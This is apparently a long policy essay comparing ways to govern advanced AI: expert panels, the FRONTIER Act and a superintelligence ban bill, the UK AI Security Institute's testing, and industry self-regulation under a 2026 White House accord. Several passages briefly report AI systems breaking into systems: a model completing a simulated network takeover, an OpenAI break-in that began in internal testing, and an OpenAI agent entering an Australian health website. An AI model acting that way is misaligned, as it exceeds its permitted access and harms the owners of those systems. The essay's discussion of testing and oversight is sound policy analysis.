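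The conferences continued through the Cold War, and participants worked on problems such as detecting secret nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The scientists' contribution is hard to judge because diplomats were negotiating during the same years. The conferences and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. However, Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend, so only one side was fully independent.

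Scientists can also trust each other without knowing what their governments are doing. A Soviet spokesman closed the 1975 Asilomar meeting by saying that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which carried on after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, contrast the state-organised treaty with the meeting scientists had organised a month earlier, but neither exposed the programme.

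Cooperation across borders did produce results on more technical matters. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a body of scientists, helped shape guidelines for genetic engineering in both Europe and the United States.

The task force that Baird convened at the Markle Foundation after September 11 dealt with a domestic subject. It started in April 2002, before there was a government commission on the attacks, and within six months it had a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information while protecting civil liberties. Baird, who is an interested party, says that the official 9/11 Commission absorbed the plan over the next 20 months and that Congress then made it law. Even by her account, the private group's plan reached Congress through a government commission. She doesn't say who funded the task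 force, but presumably the foundation did.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, met with researchers, industry leaders and civil-society groups at Asilomar. They produced 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Van Beek, who works for the institute, calls them the world's first AI governance framework. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but signing them created no legal duty.

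Van Beek does not name the meeting's funders. He says that Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research grants and was still an adviser in 2025, when Musk also had his own AI company.

### Money, access and the duty to answer

Private funders have agendas too, and the 2017 meeting shows why this matters. In a submission, Van Beek asks the US government to halt development of AI that could escape human control and to require off-switches. An institute may campaign for such measures, but if it also convenes an expert group, a government reading the group's report would want to know whether opponents of the measures were invited. Supporters of independence can reply that ministers also have agendas, and that a group can take money from several donors and publish their names.

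Neither remedy addresses the experts' stake in the outcome. The Oxford rule would exclude someone on a company's payroll but not a professor whose career depends on the research continuing. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that scientific self-regulation after Asilomar protected researchers' autonomy for a time but eventually led to "reactive distrust".

The objection about access is stronger for AI than it was for genetic engineering. The people doing the experiments attended the 1975 meeting and could describe the hazards from their own work. Much of the evidence about the newest AI systems belongs to a few companies, and some of it is classified. Morse and colleagues hope that companies will share more if they meet the experts regularly, but their plan would not compel companies to share.

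How much this matters depends on the question a group is asked. The Markle group did not need to read agencies' secrets to propose better ways of sharing them, but a group judging whether a particular model could disable a power grid would need the test results.

Independent groups are also easy to ignore. The biologists who met in 1975 avoided this because they had already asked the NIH for a committee, which was ready to act on their statement. The NIH could enforce the rules through its grants. The largest AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a research funder has no comparable power over them. A government that wanted an independent group's findings to have an effect would have to back them in some other way, such as with a licensing rule or a condition in its contracts, or at least promise to reply publicly.

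Berg himself doubted that the 1975 model would work for later controversies. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and reached agreement before an entrenched opposition formed. He expected a similar meeting to fail on issues involving economic self-interest or deep ethical disagreement, such as embryonic stem cells and genetically modified food. AI developers did raise the alarm about their own products in 2026, but they have a great deal of money at stake and disagree about whether to slow down. Berg thought politics and majority rule might be the only way to settle disputes in which people have little incentive to compromise.

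## The case for laws and permanent technical staff instead of panels

If some of these disputes can only be settled by politics and majority rule, as Berg suspected, legislatures could start voting now, and a third camp wants them to. Its members think governments already know enough to act, and that another panel would delay action or replace it, no matter who appointed the panel. Some of them want binding law, while others want government to hire its own scientists and engineers to test AI systems. Many people support both, but either can exist without the other. A legislature can pass a law that nobody in government knows how to enforce, and a department can build an excellent laboratory that has no power over the companies whose models it tests.

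### Legislating now

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, argued in September 2026 that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. He pointed out that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure, transparency and outside audits, Saxena reports. The same week, he and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said a few days earlier that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN.

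The executive branch can intervene in AI even when Congress does nothing. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. A statute could specify in advance when officials may impose such controls and how a company can appeal.

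The most developed attempt is the FRONTIER Act, the safety bill that Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, split off from their June draft and introduced on July 23. It would place heavier duties on bigger developers, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
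| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain a licensed outside verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A provisional order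 would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Companies that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities across most domains or could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and oversee the removal of those capabilities and the destruction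 of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both face the same January 3 deadline as the commission bills. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it later that month, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Trahan has begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act since it went to committee. Her November 19 outline would leave stronger state laws in force, set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and allow officials to order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Obernolte had not yet signed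 on to the changes, Lau and colleagues report, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The new Democratic majorities won't be enough to enact a law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats, with 56 seats, must find four more. Trump could veto whatever passes, and if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. At a Washington conference on December 1, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Legislation may therefore take longer than Baird's commission.

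### Do governments appoint panels to delay?

Political scientists have long suspected that governments appoint commissions to postpone decisions. A leader under pressure to regulate an industry will anger the industry by acting and voters by refusing. Appointing a commission, even one that learns nothing, lets the leader respond at once and put off the choice until voters are thinking about something else.

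Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) tested this idea in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, using 132 British public issues from 1984 to 2003, including ones where the government appointed no inquiry. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all helped explain when ministers set up inquiries. This is good evidence that self-interest affects the decision, but weaker evidence that inquiries delay legislation, because an inquiry can shield a minister from blame without holding up a law that would otherwise have passed. Most such inquiries also look back at something that went wrong, whereas an AI commission would mainly look ahead.

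Scholars have identified motives besides delay. Amy Zegart's *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004) distinguishes presidential commissions that build public support for a president's plans, those that bring information into government, and those that broker agreement among competing interests. Baird's commission would mostly broker agreement.

The delay argument doesn't fit Congress's recent record especially well. Congress never created Lieu's commission, and it still hasn't passed a law on the most powerful models. House leaders could hold up AI bills without a panel as an excuse. The argument would be stronger if a bill were ready for a vote and its opponents suddenly proposed a commission. One way to tell whether a commission is a delaying tactic is to ask whether its sponsors want other bills to keep moving while it works. By that test, Baird's proposal is not one.

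### A permanent staff of testers

The UK's AI Security Institute is the leading example of a permanent technical staff. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on its Covid vaccine taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023 turned it into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent unit inside the science and technology department. It took its present name in February 2025.

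By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, part of which pays for outside research. It hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay but well below what leading developers offer. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller, with funding of $15 million a year according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The June House draft would increase that budget and let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

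The British institute has no statute of its own, so a minister could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator. Developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, so they can limit what it sees or for how long.

The institute's tests can still produce evidence that a committee of experts could not get by reading published papers. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Staff had built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for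 the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The model's three successes in ten attempts show that it could carry out a long attack from start to finish on a weakly defended network. Because the sample is small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The institute can run the same test on the next model.

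One of the main advantages of a permanent staff is that it can repeat a test many times. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred. A panel that watches ten runs has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, while a team that does 300 has about a 95 percent chance. Panel members who meet once a month and have other jobs can't run that many tests, or spend weeks building a realistic network to test on. They are also unlikely to be available when a developer offers access to a model a few days before release.

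Permanent staff can also check other people's work. The FRONTIER Act would have officials license private verifiers and revoke the licences of any whose methods had become obsolete, which would be difficult for officials who couldn't run the tests themselves. At the December conference, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise to oversee AI. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus of more than two dozen members plans to assess AI incidents quickly by drawing on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. If those contacts work for the company that had the incident, Congress will be relying on that company's account.

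### What tests and statutes leave open

Supporters of a panel reply that measuring a risk doesn't settle whether people should accept it. The FRONTIER Act shows how much remains to be decided. Under the bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. Valuing each life at $10 million, the expected loss is

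0.01 × 100,000 × $10 million = $10 billion.

The benefits are 20 times larger, so the model would easily pass on this reading. Many people would still object to a 1 percent chance of 100,000 deaths, particularly if the benefits went to shareholders and customers while everyone bore the risk. Better testing might revise the 1 percent estimate to 0.5 or 2 percent, but it could not resolve that objection or determine who should compensate the victims.

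A law written in a hurry may also cover the wrong thing. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after a serious incident, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in started during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered it.

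The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness in its thresholds. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If researchers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. A company that had spent $5 billion on AI but did not yet have much revenue would also escape the duties of a large developer, because those duties apply only to companies with both high spending and revenue above $50 million.

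The Sanders–Casar bill depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence, and published descriptions of that definition differ. The sponsors' announcement describes a ban on systems that exceed human performance across most domains. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary in which the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second version could apply years earlier, because it includes systems that only match people. Someone would also have to decide which tasks count.

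Legislators can get advice without a commission by publishing a draft and inviting criticism, as Obernolte and Trahan did in June. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verifiers and so has a stake in the bill, credited them with substantially improving it before they introduced it. Fathom still wanted government to have ways to correct weak safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent, and Trahan's November outline includes such a power. However, most of the comments in this process come from organisations with the resources to read long bills, and nobody has to reconcile them.

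### Rivals or stages

Both bills already include panels. Under the FRONTIER Act, expert panels on specific catastrophic risks would advise the under secretary on issuing and revoking verifiers' licences. The Sanders–Casar department would have an advisory board of AI experts. Britain's taskforce also had an outside advisory board, whose members included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. People who want laws or laboratories seem to object more to waiting for expert advice than to the advice itself.

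Whether to wait depends on how costly a mistake would be to undo. Let *h* be the expected harm from each month without a law, *m* the number of months a panel needs, and *F* the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. Waiting makes sense only if

*F* > *h* × *m*.

If Congress can pass a law now and amend it when the panel reports, *F* includes only the damage done before the amendment and whatever Congress can't reverse. *F* is probably small for a law that requires companies to report incidents, since a company might waste some money on forms that Congress could later change.

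Overriding state law is riskier. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft to be the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the December conference, objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A permanent ban on superintelligence is also hard to treat as a trial measure, although its supporters would answer that building such a system might be a mistake nobody could correct.

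Congress could therefore require incident reports and outside audits first, pay for testers who can check them, and ask a panel to work on acceptable risk and liability while the evidence comes in. Panels and laws conflict when both need the same scarce time on the House or Senate floor, or when leaders use one as a reason to drop the other. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review the minimum rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year, but its expert panels would advise only on verifiers' licences. A short amendment could connect the panels to the rules by having them advise on the yearly review as well.

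## The case for leaving the work to industry

A fourth camp wants government to do little itself, whether through panels, new laws or public laboratories. Developers would test their own systems, outside auditors would check the tests, insurers would charge more for riskier products, and courts would make careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Government might bring the parties together and enforce the laws it already has.

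Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues a version of this view in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He starts from "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a strong case that it will cause serious harm. He would deal with most harms through existing law as they appear, and fill the gaps with voluntary standards negotiated by companies, officials and civil-society groups. Federal agencies could host those negotiations, so he doesn't object to government convening people as such.

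The Trump administration takes a similar line. On September 29, 2026, the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who helps run the administration's Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that "the industry bears a lot of responsibility here" for vetting what it releases, according to MeriTalk. He pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as ways to hold developers to account. But he also said, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", and suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. Verifying compliance would take the kind of technical staff the third camp wants.

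### Knowledge, liability, capture and China

One reason to rely on companies is their expertise. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that government's existing systems are poorly suited to detecting AI's dangers or judging developers' safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test these systems properly as the scarcest resource, and one that private companies increasingly hold. This is a good reason to expect little from part-time panel members who work without the companies' help, but a weaker reason for government to stay out, because it can hire such people, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute.

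In principle, liability law makes a company take account of the harm it might do to others. A company that expects to pay for an accident will spend on any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. No official has to work out in advance which precautions are best. Insurers strengthen this incentive if they charge careful companies less.

Liability works badly when the possible damage is larger than the company. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident by one in a thousand. It is worth taking because it prevents $500 million in expected losses. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so the precaution saves its owners only $100 million and they have a reason to skip it. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Insurance doesn't necessarily solve it. When private insurers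 would not fully cover a serious reactor accident, Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the nuclear industry's liability and committed public money to cover part of it.

Some in this camp distrust even a purely advisory body because they fear industry would capture it. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company gains a lot from a favourable rule, which costs each customer too little to be worth fighting. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes for four decades, never let a new carrier join the original group of major airlines. In AI, a leading developer might easily afford a $50 million safety review that a start-up could not.

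A commission can't license anyone, but it can recommend creating an agency that does. Australia gives this worry some support. On November 10, 2026, its government announced plans for a regulator that would enforce mandatory safety rules with technical help from its existing AI Safety Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). However, the government published the plan alongside a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. Ministers called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, so a failure within industry probably did more than the institute to prompt the plan.

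The last reason is competition with China. Kupor warned that "there is no magical kill switch" and that rivals would keep advancing if America slowed down. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks then blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Moonshot must have started work on its model well before the American export controls of June, so those controls can hardly explain it. The argument also applies mainly to licences and pauses, because a panel that reads evidence and writes a report doesn't slow developers down unless Congress acts on its recommendations.

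### Does public money displace private money?

Terence Kealey, a biochemist and former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, objects to public research funding in general. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), he argued that when governments pay for research, companies and donors pay for less of it, and that the private loss exceeds the public gain. If *d* is the private spending lost for each public dollar, total research spending changes by

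1 − *d*

for each public dollar. Kealey's claim is that *d* is greater than 1. If *d* were 1.2, a government that spent $100 million would leave the country with $20 million less research.

Kealey also rejects the idea that research is a public good. In *Modelling Science as a Contribution Good* (2014), he and Martin Ricketts argue that using other people's findings takes expertise, which organisations mostly keep by doing research of their own. A developer that waited for its competitors' safety studies might have no one able to apply them. This weakens the free-rider problem, although a developer could still easily use a simple finding, such as a warning that a particular safeguard fails, without having paid for the research.

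The empirical studies disagree, partly because they look at different kinds of spending. In support of Kealey's view, Scott Wallsten (2000) found that grants from a US programme for small companies replaced the companies' own research spending roughly dollar for dollar. *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2003) found a link between economic growth and research by businesses but no clear link with other research, though it cautioned that its methods could miss indirect benefits. Austan Goolsbee (1998) showed that some federal research money goes into higher pay for scientists, because their number can't rise quickly. The higher pay would raise companies' costs too.

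Other evidence suggests the opposite. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole (2000) reviewed several decades of studies and found that only about a third reported displacement overall. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars and politics more than an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded research in the same industry, which makes *d* negative in that case.

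Kealey's general law therefore looks wrong, but public funding does displace private research when government pays for work that companies would have done anyway or competes with them for scarce staff. AI researchers are scarce, so a large public programme might raise salaries as well as produce findings. Displacement should be smallest for studies that companies have little reason to fund, such as ones that might show their products are dangerous. It is barely a concern for a panel that reviews existing work for $2 million a year.

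### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration acted on its preference for industry on September 29, 2026. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the Accord to systems that outperform people.

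The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments in the one-page document. On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying them out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Commitment | What each company does | Date |
|---|---|---|
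| Internal controls | Monitors its models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking into systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Independently assesses whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
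| Board committee | Has independent directors oversee the system and receive the reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The Accord doesn't penalize a company for missing a date. It also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories agreed only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. A company that ignored its promise would still face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception.

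The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the intended controls may be weak. If a developer's policy were to check one in every thousand actions its agents take, the auditor could confirm that it did so without asking whether that was enough. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers, by contrast, would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. The minimum standards might help, but the companies set them themselves, and they are due a month after the companies hire their auditors. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

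Earlier voluntary schemes have a mixed record. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) compares the Accord with the safety commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept those commitments, and the average score was a little over half. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that then had no real sanctions, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Joining may have let some companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

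### How a self-regulator could grow out of the Accord

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and can punish those who break them. The industry pays for it and largely runs it. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The government is more involved in FINRA than the term "self-regulatory" suggests. Federal law authorises it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its rules, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). Public representatives must also outnumber industry representatives on its board.

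Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version on July 14, 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to sell in the United States. Eastland and Cook found that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

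The three companies then went ahead without government. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hoped to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). The planners hadn't decided whether it would also test models itself.

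The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and each of them needs an auditor. A joint organisation could write the standards and decide which auditors are qualified. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may permit industry leaders to set one up, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

Clayton's permission would not protect the companies from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. Le360 reports that this is part of the reason a self-regulator would need a statute. It would also need one to bind companies that didn't want to join. Congress would then have to give a public agency real control over the self-regulator, because courts have limited how much government power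 private bodies can use on their own. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Self-regulation can work with this kind of backing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with large safety improvements but shows how much it relied on the federal nuclear regulator when a utility resisted. An AI self-regulator with similar authority would supplement government oversight, which many in this camp hoped to avoid.

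### Objections and replies

Critics say that self-regulation lets companies judge their own work. The Council on Foreign Relations' article compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts self-regulatory organisations only as part of a wider system. Supporters can reply that auditors who approve a dangerous model may lose their reputation and face lawsuits. Those threats work only if outsiders learn what went wrong, and the Australian case shows that disclosure can fall short even when the victim is a government.

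The fear of capture also counts against industry bodies. A regulator may come under the influence of large companies over time, but the planned standards authority would start with three of them in charge. 李 reports that its planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some people in the industry feared its standards would become a barrier to smaller rivals. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of AI companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone.

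Several leading developers don't want government to leave the work to them, which is also awkward for this camp. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a body with federal oversight, and on September 23 Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. One reply is that established companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Kupor declined to guess at executives' motives, but said companies that believe they can't control a harmful product should take their duties under existing law seriously. Self-interest could equally explain the opposition of Zuckerberg and Huang, whose public objections, 李 reports, helped stall the draft executive order. Zuckerberg later called the Accord "a significant positive step". The companies' motives don't show whether a rule would make people safer.

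The Accord covers hacking, weapons and models that misbehave, but not who should gain if AI makes a few companies very rich and puts many people out of work. That question isn't for any company to decide. An auditor can't settle it either, and a court can only apply existing tax and labour law. Supporters of the industry view would reply that elected legislators should decide distribution and that no special body is needed. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants experts to decide the question, but legislators would still need estimates of who is losing work and what different remedies would cost. Developers have much of the relevant data, and they also have an interest in the answer.

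## Who sits on a panel, and whether mixed expertise improves its judgement

A panel that needs developers' data has to decide whether to give developers seats as well. Arguments about membership often mix two questions, which disciplines a panel needs and whether its members' interests will bias them. Some people want philosophers or economists on a panel because they think computer scientists alone would miss part of the problem, while those who object to technology executives usually think a member with money at stake will read the evidence differently. Mixing disciplines doesn't rule out conflicts of interest, since fifteen professors from fifteen departments could all own shares in the same AI company, and a panel made up only of machine-learning researchers might have no financial stake at all.

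### The statistics of a mixed panel

When several experts estimate the same quantity, their average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical member's estimate, because some of their errors cancel out. How many cancel depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance σ², the usual measure of how widely errors scatter, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if one member's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they all go wrong together. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of ρσ² each, then dividing by *n*², gives the error variance of the average:

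σ²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ).

Suppose a panel has to estimate how many months it will be until AI agents can break into a well-defended power company. If all its members trained in the same field and read the same test results, their errors might have a correlation of 0.6. If they came from several fields, the correlation might be 0.2. Both figures are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Members | Correlation | Error variance of the average |
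|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.63σ² |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.61σ² |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.25σ² |

Doubling the size of the uniform panel barely reduces its error variance, which would stay above 0.6σ² even with a thousand members. Replacing its members with a more varied group of 15 cuts the variance by more than half.

Outsiders may know less about AI, so their individual errors could be larger. In this example the mixed panel still does better unless its members' error variance exceeds about two and a half times that of the specialists. A philosopher guessing about computer security could easily exceed that limit, so variety helps only among people who know something relevant to the estimate.

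The formula also assumes that errors scatter around the right answer. If every field underestimates AI in the same way, averaging their estimates won't correct the error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks. About half were subject experts and the rest "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. A follow-up paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

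Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made a bolder claim for variety in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In their computer simulations, a random group of problem solvers often beat a group of the best individual performers, because the best performers searched in similar ways. But the simulated problems were close to random, so doing well on one barely predicted doing well on the next. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that the best performers regained their advantage on problems with more structure, where expertise carries over. Most questions about AI probably have at least some of that structure.

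None of this applies to questions of value, such as whether to accept a 1 percent chance of killing 100,000 people in return for large economic benefits. Unlike the number of months until a capability arrives, the answer isn't a fact that a panel can estimate. Averaging ten members who would accept the risk with five who would never accept it produces a position that nobody holds. A panel may still want varied members for such questions, because they will notice different objections and speak for different people, but it should then report the disagreement and the reasons for it.

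### What happens when mixed groups meet

Medicine offers some of the closest evidence, because expert panels often rate when a treatment is appropriate. Ian Coulter, Alan Adams and Paul Shekelle (1995) compared a panel of only chiropractors with a mixed panel that rated the same uses of spinal manipulation for back pain. The all-chiropractor panel judged more of the uses appropriate. This shows that membership can change a finding when the evidence stays the same, though it doesn't prove that the mixed panel was right. It is also hard to separate disciplines from interests, because chiropractors both know more about the treatment and earn a living from it, and AI developers are in much the same position.

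Sujin and Irwin Horwitz (2007) combined the results of earlier studies and found that work teams with more varied job-related skills and backgrounds tended to perform somewhat better. However, most of these teams had a manager and a shared employer, and a government panel may have neither.

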